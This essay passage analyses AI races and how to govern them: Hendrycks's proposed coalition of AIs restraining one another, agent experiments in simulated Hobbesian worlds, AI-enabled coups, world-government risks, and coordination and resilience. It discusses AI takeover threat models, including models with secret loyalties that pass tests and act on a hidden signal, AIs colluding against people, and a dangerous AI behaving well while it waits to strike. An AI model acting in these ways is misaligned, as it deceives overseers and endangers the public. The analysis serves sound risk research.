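All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. They could also redirect evolution by changing what spreads. For instance, a singleton could remove enough rule-breaking AI systems to cancel their advantage, and no rival could overtake it in the meantime. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom argued that without this kind of control, evolution might eliminate much of what people value in life.

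Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, partly because human societies have already grown from small bands into states and international organisations. He doesn't assume it will be good.

In 2014 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander brought this way of thinking to a much larger audience with his essay "Meditations on Moloch". Moloch is an ancient god of child sacrifice, and Alexander uses the name for any competition that makes everyone give up something they value. In one of his examples, rats arrive on an island with so much food that they have time to make art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. Rats that give up art to search for food then leave more offspring than the others, and eventually no rat makes art, although none of them wanted that.

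Alexander thinks four things have protected people from the worst of this. Resources have sometimes been plentiful. Physical limits have stopped some kinds of exploitation, since a worker without food or sleep gets little done. Competition has often rewarded companies for giving customers what they want. People have also coordinated, which takes an agreement and some way to enforce it. He expects technology to weaken the first three protections, which would leave people relying mostly on coordination.

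But the people who enforce agreements also compete with one another for votes, money and promotion. Alexander considers giving all power to a monarch, who has supposedly already won every competition, but points out that everyone would then depend on the monarch's whims. Real monarchs also have to keep their generals and officials loyal, so they haven't escaped competition either. Alexander ends up hoping for a superintelligent AI, also a singleton, that shares human values and can permanently suppress its competitors.

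Nintil's *slaying alexanders moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and argues that making them 95% selfish would be enough for a much happier result. The two-developer game suggests that this depends on how much harm racing would do. A developer gains 2 by racing against a careful rival. If it gave other people's losses 5% as much weight as its own, it would hold back only when their losses from racing would total more than 40. A little kindness could therefore prevent the worst disasters, if developers recognised the danger and competition didn't drive out the kinder ones.

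### Why Hendrycks wants a coalition

Hendrycks begins his case for an AI Leviathan by arguing that good design has limits. Even if developers gave every AI system a sensible goal, the systems could get in one another's way. In 2010, for example, the US Department of Agriculture ran a campaign to persuade Americans to eat more cheese while another federal agency was urging them to eat less saturated fat. AI systems might also hand parts of a task to other AIs, which could put their own survival or influence ahead of the task, as departments in large companies sometimes do.

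Giving every AI the same goal would not solve this. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that a city can become highly segregated even if all its residents want some diversity. People move only when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, but each move changes the neighbourhood for those who remain, so some of them move too. Hendrycks concludes that people have to influence how AI systems behave together, as well as design each one well.

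Rules could help only if someone enforces them. Hendrycks points out that laws do little good in a dictatorship where the enforcers break them. In his textbook, he adds that humanity may not be strong enough to stop advanced AIs that seek power. Other AIs might be strong enough to stop them.

His model for this is the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's idea of a reverse dominance hierarchy. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and mates with whichever females he chooses. Boehm argued that human groups prevented this by joining forces against anyone who tried to dominate them. They started with ridicule or disobedience, and in extreme cases they expelled or killed the person. Weapons made this easier, because a weak person with a weapon could kill a strong one.

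An AI Leviathan would apply the same method to AI. AI systems with different goals would cooperate to stop any one of them from seizing too much control, and might "domesticate" the others. Hendrycks wants developers to build the technical means for this cooperation early, to avoid repeating the mistake of the internet's designers, who paid little attention to security and left a network that decades of repairs have not made safe. But he doesn't specify which AIs would join the coalition, how they would recognise a dangerous one, or what they would do to stop it.

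Hendrycks's wording may explain why people mistake the coalition for a central authority. He writes that its members delegate their power in exchange for protection, as Hobbes's subjects do, and his textbook describes a Leviathan as "a powerful entity" that can control or influence others. Because a coalition acts only if enough of its members agree, it is harder to misuse than a sovereign who can act alone, but it may also fail to act in time. A coalition strong enough to defeat every possible challenger would still be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because a singleton can contain many independent agents.

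Economist Samuel Hammond's 2023 essay series "AI and Leviathan" uses "Leviathan" differently, to mean the human state. Hammond worries that people and companies will adopt AI faster than governments do, which could leave states too weak to govern or push them towards mass surveillance. He focuses more on this problem than on having AIs help restrain other AIs, as Hendrycks proposes.

### How strong would the coalition have to be?

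An AI Leviathan works only if no single AI is stronger than all the others combined. Hobbes could assume this about people, but AI systems won't necessarily be roughly equal in strength. Hendrycks notes that power and wealth are often very concentrated and cites an estimate that eight billionaires own as much as the poorest half of humanity.

Two hypothetical groups of ten AIs illustrate how much the concentration of power matters. In one group, each AI's power is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the second has half as much as the strongest and the third has a third as much. In the other, power is proportional to 1 divided by the rank squared, so the second has a quarter as much as the strongest and the third has a ninth.

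| Share of total power | Power falls as 1/rank | Power falls as 1/rank² |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest AI | 34% | 65% |
| Second | 17% | 16% |
| Third | 11% | 7% |
| Other seven together | 37% | 12% |

If power falls as 1/rank among ten AIs, the strongest has 34% of it and the other nine have 66%. A coalition with just over half of that 66% can defeat the strongest. The second, third and fourth would be enough by themselves, with 37%. If power falls as 1/rank², all nine together have only 35%, and the coalition fails. Adding weaker AIs would not help, because even if the ranking continued forever, all the AIs below the strongest would have only 39% of the power.

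The coalition can also fail when the weaker AIs would have enough power to win if they all joined. If power falls as 1/rank but the second-strongest AI sides with the strongest, those two have 51%, and the other eight cannot win. The second AI might well do this if it expected the strongest to win. International relations scholars call this bandwagoning. In his textbook, Hendrycks gives the example of a military coup whose leaders promise rewards to anyone who joins early. Each person who changes sides makes the coup more likely to succeed, which persuades others to follow. He fears that governments could do the same with a threatening AI, sheltering it in return for benefits even though they would all be safer if they opposed it together.

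Copies of a model might be especially likely to side with each other. Biologists use Hamilton's rule to explain much of the help that animals give their relatives. Under this rule, evolution favours helping when rb > c, where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper and r is how closely related they are. For full siblings r is one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. If identical AIs treated one another as having an r of 1, any benefit greater than the cost would be enough. Hendrycks expects that similar AIs may favour one another in this way. Ten AIs built on two or three underlying models might then behave more like two or three AIs.

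If each AI's power is proportional to 1/rank, and the strongest AI then doubles its power while the others' power stays the same, its share of the total rises from 34% to 51%. The coalition would also have to stop it before then, perhaps before it had done anything obviously wrong.

The coalition also faces a collective action problem, since each member would prefer to let the others take the risks. A small coalition might avoid this problem. If only the second, third and fourth AIs were willing to act, any two of them would be too weak, so each would know that its help was essential.

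These calculations assume that the members' power adds up. Among humans, a weapon can make a small person a match for a much larger one, and a similar equaliser could let a weak coalition defeat a strong AI. Hendrycks warns that people may not find such an equaliser if advanced AIs are robust and have few vulnerabilities.

### What would keep the coalition on humanity's side?

AIs that learned to cooperate against a dangerous AI could also cooperate against people. Hendrycks says this would be catastrophic, so he wants humans to remain part of the coalition. But humans may have little to offer the other members.

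He compares the relationship to that between corals and the algae that live inside them. The coral gives the algae shelter and some of the chemicals they need. In return, the algae produce oxygen and pass on as much as 90% of the organic material they make. But the algae need what the coral provides, whereas advanced AIs might do most things more efficiently without people.

The textbook makes the same point with a rule about returning favours. If one agent gives up c to provide another with a benefit b, and expects a similar favour back, helping is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting again is greater than c/b. Suppose an AI gives up 1 to help. The chance of meeting again must be above 25% if another AI would return a favour worth 4, and above 91% if a human could return only 1.1. A human might also take hours to return a favour that another AI could return in seconds.

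One of Hendrycks's suggestions is to build AI systems that cannot work properly unless humans are doing well. But he expects evolution to find a way around such measures eventually, and recommends them mainly to gain time.

Punishment might not remove the danger either. Human societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations, yet both survive. Hendrycks reports Boehm's explanation that predatory people usually behave well when misbehaving would get them caught, so they still pass on their tendencies. A dangerous AI could likewise cooperate for years while waiting for the coalition to weaken.

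A coalition can even enforce a rule that none of its members wants. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves painful electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses or who fails to enforce the rule. Every citizen hates the rule, but anyone who resists alone will die. AIs that punished one another for failing to cooperate could get stuck enforcing a bad rule in the same way, and there would be no ruler for people to persuade or replace.

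Hendrycks accepts that an AI Leviathan replaces the danger from a single AI with the danger that a whole system will fail, but he thinks it plausible that a group of AIs with different goals would be safer than one powerful AI. The textbook adds that institutions can become corrupt or inefficient, and that power inside the coalition could gradually pass to a few AIs at the top, making the coalition more like Hobbes's sovereign.

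### Experiments with artificial rulers

Researchers have begun to test Hobbesian arrangements on AI agents. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) put nine agents in a simulated world where food was scarce. All ran on GPT-3.5, a model much weaker than today's. Each agent began with two units of food and ten of land, ate one unit a day, and could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away. The researchers instructed the agents to look after themselves, and none ever gave anything away.

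An agent facing a robber could resist or concede. Stronger agents were more likely to win fights. An agent that conceded became the robber's subordinate permanently and could expect the robber to protect it from others in return. If its new superior later conceded to another agent, the subordinate came under that agent's control too. Dai and colleagues considered a commonwealth to have formed once every agent answered, directly or through others, to a single sovereign. This happened in all four runs with the standard settings. In the run they describe in detail, it happened on day 21.

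They then compared behaviour before and after a sovereign emerged, across 85 runs that included many variations on those settings.

| Share of all actions | Before a sovereign | After a sovereign |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted robberies | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Trades accepted | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The decline in robbery is large, but the rules of the simulation helped produce a sovereign. Once an agent submitted to another, it could never leave, so the number of independent agents could only fall. Subordinates also could not refuse when a superior robbed them, which explains at least part of the fall in resistance. Agents became more willing to offer trades, but others accepted only about 30% of the offers, a slightly smaller share than before.

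The outcome also depended on the agents' settings. Agents that remembered more of their past reached a commonwealth sooner. Those that remembered only the previous day took more than 90 days on average, and some never reached one. When Dai and colleagues restricted the model to its most likely responses, the agents did nothing but rob and resist.

Dominant agents did much more damage in an experiment in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026). Four agents shared a pool worth $120 for up to twelve rounds. Whatever they left doubled before the next round, up to $120, so together they could safely take half of a full pool each round. If less than $12 remained, the pool collapsed.

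In one version, all four agents had the same powers, and each could take up to $30 a round. In the others, three ordinary agents chose first and a dominant agent saw their choices before taking its own share. A "boss" had the same $30 limit as everyone else, but a "king" could take everything left. Some kings could also lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table combines the results for six models, with five runs of each version per model.

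| Version | Runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal agents | 27 of 30 | 11.5 |
| With a boss | 14 of 30 | 8.2 |
| With a king | 7 of 30 | 4.5 |
| With a king who could lie | 4 of 30 | 3.8 |

Greedy kings also hurt themselves. Agents earned a third of whatever they took, plus a quarter of what remained in the pool. Suppose the others left $60 in the first round. A king who took all of it would earn $20, and one who took nothing would earn $15. But if he took nothing, the pool would grow back to $120, and he could earn another $15 in each of the remaining eleven rounds. Taking everything would therefore earn him $5 more in the first round but lose him $165 over the rest of the game.

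Hobbes expected a monarch to look after the people because a ruler with poor and weak subjects is poor and weak too. The game gave kings a similar interest in preserving the pool, but most of the models didn't act on it. With GPT-4o, the pool survived in all five runs with an honest king, who took little until the final rounds. But the GPT-4o mini king took about 96% of what remained, and the pool lasted one round.

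Borah's kings could take from the others but had no power to punish overuse or protect anyone, so they were not sovereigns in Hobbes's sense. Dai and colleagues' sovereigns were closer to what Hobbes had in mind. Neither experiment let weaker agents unite to overthrow a stronger one, so neither tested the coalition that Hendrycks proposes.

Games in which group members can punish one another come closer. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people cooperated more when they could punish those who contributed nothing, and even chose to move to groups that allowed punishment. The paper's own version uses AI agents and adds managers and elections so that the agents compete for power.

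AI agents may be less willing to do their share. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) gave language models a similar choice between groups with and without a way to enforce cooperation. The models trained to reason at length before answering tended to free-ride, leaving others to contribute to the common good. That is a bad sign for an AI Leviathan, whose members would have to make sacrifices and take risks to restrain a dangerous AI. More capable models might also be better at recognizing when they could leave the job to others.

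*AgentCity* (2026) proposes to enforce agreements between AI agents without a ruler, which it calls "the sword without the sovereign". It relies on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out agreements automatically. An agent that breaks an agreement loses money it has staked, and there is no official it could bribe to overlook the breach. But the contracts can punish only breaches they detect, and the penalty cannot exceed the stake. An AI powerful enough to take control of the computers running the contracts could ignore them.

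## Would an authority strong enough to end the race be a greater danger than the race?

An authority that could end an AI race would need the power to overrule the world's most powerful companies and governments. Its leaders might then be too strong for anyone to remove. In 1689, John Locke made this objection to absolute rulers like Hobbes's sovereign, mocking people who guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be eaten by lions.

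Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same danger in their chapter on malicious use. Fear of AI-assisted terrorism could drive governments to watch their citizens intensely and let only a trusted minority use powerful AI. They warn that this could easily become an overcorrection and lead to a totalitarian regime that AI then keeps in power. They count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, along with human extinction.

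### How AI could help a small group rule

Dictators have always needed police officers to listen to telephone calls, soldiers to confront crowds and officials to keep records, and any of these people may refuse an order or change sides. When Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

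AI could do much of the work for which a government needs officials and soldiers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to process so much information that an ever smaller group could watch and control a population without millions of willing officials. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire. A government could also offer a "fact-checking" AI that corrects most common errors but gives false answers about the government's crimes.

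A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. Suppose each person who knows about a planned coup has a 1% chance of revealing it. A plot with 1,000 members would stay secret about once in 23,000 attempts, whereas a plot with ten members would stay secret 90% of the time.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a handful of people, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obeyed nobody else. The people who build AI could make it secretly loyal to themselves, so that military robots passed every security test and later joined a coup. A few senior people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design until they were strong enough to take over.

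A central AI project could make a coup easier. If ten developers compete, a secret loyalty in one developer's systems affects only its own customers, and the other nine developers' systems could help resist a coup. If every army and ministry uses one project's systems, a single secret loyalty could affect them all. But ten developers also means ten groups of insiders who might try to seize power, and a race leaves less time to check any of them. Nobody has yet carried out a coup using AI in this way, so the argument rests on forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

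### A state with no rivals

Many dictatorships have fallen because other countries defeated them in war or showed their citizens a better way to live, but under a world government there would be no other countries.

In a 2005 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it can find successors who still believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime must either expose its future leaders to foreign ideas, which may destroy their faith in the system, or fall dangerously behind. Caplan therefore saw the main dangers as technology that solves the problem of succession and movement towards world government.

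A world state could stagnate without being overtaken because it would have no rivals. In a passage that Assadi quotes, Caplan suggests that economic and scientific stagnation might even make such a state more stable, because officials would find it easier to avoid all change than to work out which changes threatened the regime.

AI might also allow a dictatorship to outlast its dictator. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that totalitarian regimes have often fallen at moments of weakness, such as a dictator's death, and that an AI would be hard to "kill". Assadi describes how advanced AI systems could preserve a set of values indefinitely by correcting errors in their data, making copies of themselves and returning to an earlier state if their goals drifted. Assadi presents these methods as reasons humanity might be able to choose its own future, but the same methods would preserve a dictator's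 values just as well.

In a 2008 Econlib post about his book chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. The chapter also gives a chance of 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses and said that he had never lost a night's sleep over the threat, but the 250-fold difference shows how heavily his fear depends on unification. He thought that exaggerated fears of disaster might persuade countries to unite.

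In *Will World Government Rot?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson worries that global institutions might decay. He observes that large software systems become so tangled that programmers eventually throw them away and start again. Legal systems grow more complicated and harder to change, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. Industries with many different firms seem to keep innovating, but innovation drops sharply when very few firms dominate. Hanson asks whether global institutions will behave like the competitive industries or like the ageing firms. He does not claim to know, but wonders whether a very simple government made of separate parts would rot less.

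Decay might bring down a tyranny, but under a single world government there would be no healthy state elsewhere to take over. In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson argues that even a harmful world government could easily preserve itself because it would face no outside threats, though he also expects it to promise more than it could deliver. He later decided that he had missed the most worrying possibility, a world government that is good at pursuing the wrong goals, which he describes in Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*.

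People also couldn't escape a global authority's policies by moving abroad. A supporter of globalisation opposes world government partly for this reason in an essay published by the Cato Institute.

Most of these arguments are about a government that rules everything. An agency that only limited AI training would leave countries free to compete in other ways, and people free to move between them. The agency would be much more dangerous if it also owned the strongest AI, because it could use that AI to take further powers.

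### Could the race itself end in tyranny?

Power could become concentrated even without an authority to end the race, because one competitor might win outright. Assadi points out that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%. A similar acceleration might take a country with 15% today, roughly the share of the United States or China, to 95% and allow it to conquer the world.

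That would take a much larger jump than Britain's. The ratio of Britain's economy to the rest of the world's rose from 1:99 to 15:85, about a 17-fold increase. The same increase would take a country from 15% of the world economy to about 76%. Going from 15% to 95% would take more than a hundredfold increase. Several countries might also accelerate at nearly the same time, and a poor country can deter a rich one. Assadi's example is North Korea, which has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul.

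Still, a country or company that won a race would face few limits on its power unless it had accepted them beforehand, and Katzke and Futerman warn of tyranny inside the winning country. Countries negotiating to create an authority could at least insist on limits before it became powerful.

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives a more general reason for strong global governance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

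His main example is a world in which anybody can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government that bans physics research will struggle to explain why without giving away the secret. It cannot confiscate all the glass and metal, and harsh penalties won't deter everyone. If even one person in a million wants to destroy a city, that is thousands of people worldwide.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve its coordination problems, and people have varied motives. These motives include self-interest and, in a few cases, a willingness to destroy civilisation even at great cost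 to themselves. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade.

An AI race between states resembles a scenario that Bostrom calls "safe first strike", in which each state has a strong incentive to use a technology destructively, although all would be better off if none did. He names AI as one technology that might create such incentives. An effective global authority could forbid every state from using the technology that way. Better policing would not help, because the states themselves are the danger.

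Bostrom doubts that countries could wait for the danger to become obvious and then create the authority. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, but after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament. A new technology might leave countries far less time.

Bostrom's case for global governance is serious but limited. He isn't sure his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages of stronger policing and governance, because he thinks people already know them well, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh them. He also accepts that, as far as his hypothesis goes, one superpower that could impose its will on everyone in an emergency would be enough, which is unlikely to reassure Caplan and Hanson.

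The answer depends on the size of both dangers. Suppose an unmanaged race has a 20% chance of ending in permanent catastrophe, including tyranny by the winner. Suppose also that an authority would cut this to 5%, but might itself become an equally bad tyranny. The authority then makes the world safer only if its chance of becoming a tyranny is below about 16%. If that chance were 25%, as Caplan estimates, the race would be the greater danger only if its risk were above about 29%. Caplan's estimate is for a full world government over a very long time, so it may be far too high for a specialised agency, and good safeguards could lower the chance further.

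### Would the safeguards hold?

Hendrycks and colleagues would like a future in which extremely dangerous AI systems either do not exist or belong to a democratically accountable body that uses them only for everyone's benefit. Strong checks and balances would limit control over AI. Governments would monitor people only as much as needed to make the risks negligible, and could not use the monitoring to suppress dissent. Davidson and his co-authors would also limit what AI systems do for the people in charge. All of these safeguards are harder to enforce against a body that controls the strongest AI.

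Elections protect people only if the losers leave office. A president who loses usually has to leave, partly because soldiers and officials may not obey one who stays. AI systems that take orders only from the president would remove that pressure to leave. Voters would also find it hard to judge an authority whose most important work was secret.

The danger from such an authority adds up over time. If each election has a 1% chance of choosing a leader who abolishes elections, there is a 22% chance of this happening within 25 elections. A country that makes this mistake may recover with help from abroad, but people under a world authority would have nobody outside it to help them.

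**Divided powers.** Several independent bodies could each hold a key to the strongest AI, so that none could use it alone. Bostrom suggests something similar for surveillance, which he calls "structured transparency". Several parties would have to give permission before the surveillance system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed for a legitimate purpose.

The number of keys matters. Suppose there are five key-holders, each with a 10% chance of approving an abuse of power and, separately, a 10% chance of failing to approve a necessary action in an emergency.

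| Approvals needed | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a necessary action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 99.999% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring three approvals looks very good only because the example assumes that the five decide independently. If the same leader appoints all of them, or the same AI advises them, they may go wrong together. A division of powers can also fail if one group takes physical control. Bostrom notes that the leaders of the 1991 Soviet coup at one point held all three briefcases for launching the country's nuclear weapons.

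Keys are also useless if somebody has a copy of the AI that works without them. The key-holders would need their own engineers to check for copies, and their own capable AI systems, so that they did not have to rely on the people they were checking. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing the most advanced systems among several institutions and buying AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. These measures would make a takeover harder, but they would also give thieves more places to steal from and weaken the monopoly that was supposed to end the race.

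The minimum monitoring needed to make risks negligible could be very extensive. To show what an extreme case might require, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI would analyse the recordings and alert officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

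Limiting an AI race would take much less than this as long as inspectors could watch data centres instead of people, but it would take more as training became cheaper.

A government could build a powerful surveillance system and leave most of it switched off until an emergency. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler would only have to turn the key. But he argues that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one that frightened governments would build during a crisis. This argument is plausible, but it could justify almost any increase in surveillance, since nobody can observe the worse system that the increase supposedly prevented.

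Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gave the order. This would restore some of the protection that soldiers provide today by refusing such orders. But anyone who controls a model's weights can retrain it to comply, so outsiders would need to check that the version in use was still the one they had approved.

Secret loyalties would be harder to find. An AI system could behave normally in every test and reveal its loyalty only when it received a particular signal, much as Volkswagen's software behaved differently on the road than in emissions tests. Auditors would have to inspect the training process and the model's internals as well as its answers.

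This safeguard also conflicts with another aim of AI safety, keeping AI systems under human control. A system that is allowed to disobey its operators might do so by mistake, or because someone has tricked it into believing a coup is under way. Developers can limit this danger by training the system only to stop helping and never to resist being switched off. But its operators could then switch it off and replace it with a more obedient system.

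These safeguards would be easiest to set up before any institution had much stronger AI than everybody else, because leaders have more reason to accept limits while they do not know who will end up in control. Separating the power to forbid AI from the power to build it would also help. An inspectorate that could cut off a data centre's chip supply but could not build AI would have no superhuman system to turn against its overseers. It would depend on national governments to enforce its decisions, which would make it easier to restrain but also easier for a major power to defy.

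### How likely is it that nothing stops the competition?

A world government is only one of Assadi's three ways to stop unwanted competition, along with strong coordination and a strong advantage for defence. The chance that all three are missing sets a minimum for the chance of a future that nobody chose:

P(competition shapes the future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

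Suppose that each probability on the right is 70%. The minimum is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Each probability has to take account of the ones before it because the three are related. For example, countries that fail to form a world government because they distrust one another may also be worse at other kinds of coordination.

The result is a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to control the future. Assadi points out that even one that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time Earth can support life. The formula also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. A 20% chance that this assumption is false would lower the minimum from 34% to about 27%.

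The formula treats all three routes alike, so people who fear a world government can try to make the other two more likely instead. With no chance of a world government, the minimum in the example would rise from 34% to 49%. It would return to 34% if the chances of strong coordination and strong defence each rose from 30% to about 41%. Assadi suggests that promoting coordination may be more promising than promoting a world government, which would risk creating a global tyranny.

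The distinction between coordination and government is not always sharp. Assadi uses the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence. The International Atomic Energy Agency falls well short of this, because it can offer or withhold help with nuclear power but cannot send troops. Global institutions that could enforce their own decisions would have become a world government.

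### Rules made by the participants

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that solved collective action problems without a ruler. Assadi describes one of her cases, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who were in danger of overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places, spaced so that boats did not interfere with each other. They drew lots for their starting places and moved along one place each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones.

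The fishers enforced these rules themselves and needed no outside police force, because anyone who took somebody else's place was easy to see and the person entitled to it that day had a good reason to object.

AI developers have some of the same advantages. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, they understand one another's work better than most officials do, and each would gain by exposing a rival that cheated. But they can't see a rival's secret training run the way a fisher can see a boat. And while overfishing mainly hurt the fishers themselves, AI companies could agree on a level of risk that was far too high for everyone else.

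Ostrom found that lasting arrangements usually let the people affected by the rules help change them. For AI, that would mean including many people outside the industry. Lasting arrangements also tended to punish a first offence lightly and repeated offences more heavily. Light first penalties suit late reports or sloppy record-keeping, but they would be useless if a first offence caused a catastrophe. The Alanya fishers also spent about a decade improving their system by trial and error, which AI developers may not be able to do safely.

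Technology might ease the conflict between transparency and security that makes arms control difficult. Assadi mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a country might use one to prove that a data centre had kept to a limit on training without disclosing anything about its models.

States could also pay a deposit in advance and lose it if they broke the agreement. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed this for climate treaties, and Assadi suggests it could work for other agreements. In the two-developer game, an expected penalty above 2 makes care the better choice, so a deposit of 5 would be enough if inspectors caught more than 40% of violations. Whoever held the money and decided when a state had forfeited it would have real power, but much less than whoever commanded the strongest AI.

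A more speculative idea is for rivals to build "treaty bots" together, robots that would enforce their agreement automatically. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the design, which could be hard. Assadi cites a 2015 contest to write code that appeared to verify nuclear warheads honestly but secretly cheated. The winning program changed the amount of data it analysed during an inspection, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then claim to have destroyed weapons it had kept.

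Some people expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this because a neural network may be almost as hard for an AI to read as a brain is for a person. Future technology may also help liars more than it helps people who want to prove their honesty.

### Making defence easier

If a community can defend itself easily, it can ignore competitors without agreeing on anything with them. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. For a long time, the farmers who were displacing hunter-gatherers elsewhere could not sail to remote islands, so the islanders remained hunter-gatherers, and some still are.

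Governments can make some kinds of defence easier. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend testing wastewater for new diseases, using ultraviolet light against germs and improving protective equipment. Bostrom would favour better disease monitoring and air filters over research that makes attacks easier. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called on developers to speed up defensive technologies in particular, partly because such technologies can protect people without concentrating power.

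Defensive technology can also help an attacker. Assadi considers what would happen if it became easy to block nuclear missiles. If only one nuclear power could do it, it might use its own missiles to conquer the world. The technology would be much less dangerous if every country got it at about the same time, although a country with stronger conventional forces might then be tempted to attack. Tools that find weaknesses in software raise a similar problem, because defenders can use them to repair the weaknesses and attackers can use them to break in.

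Protection from attack also does not end economic competition. Careful AI companies in a country with perfect air defences and unbreakable computer security could still lose their customers to careless foreign ones. To escape that pressure, the country would have to accept being poorer than its rivals and be sure that their wealth would never let them overcome its defences.

### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) propose a broad set of defences against AI risks and call resilience the most neglected part. They regard AI as transformative, but expect the pace of social change to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI. They therefore want to reform the institutions that organise knowledge, work and government.

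Narayanan and Kapoor had taken a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They argued against restricting powerful AI to a few organisations because this would create single points of failure and reduce competition. Researchers at RAND (2026) want governments to make resilience, which they define as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, the central goal of AI policy. They contrast this with the response to social media, when governments did little and left society no stronger.

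Resilience is attractive in an AI race mainly because a country can improve its own without signing a treaty, inspecting foreign data centres or trusting a foreign government. For example, a hospital that can work on paper for a week is safer from a cyberattack, whether the attacker is a criminal, a rival state or an escaped AI.

But resilience reduces the damage from a race without removing the incentive to race. In the earlier liability example, racing added a 1% chance of an accident that cost other people 1,000, an expected cost of 10. If better preparation prevented four-fifths of the damage, the expected cost would fall to 2, but the developers' payoffs would not change, so they would still race.

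Resilience also cannot reverse human extinction, and it may not reverse a takeover by an AI system or a small group of people. It works better if institutions have time to adapt, as Kapoor and colleagues expect them to. If AI systems could find and exploit a new weakness within hours, an electricity company that took months to update its software would remain exposed, even with good long-term plans.

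A government is harder for anyone to take over if it buys AI from several suppliers, keeps enough people who can run essential services without AI, and protects independent courts and newspapers. The extra suppliers and staff also help it keep working if one supplier's systems fail. But spare staff and duplicate systems cost money, so companies and governments under competitive pressure will be tempted to do without them.
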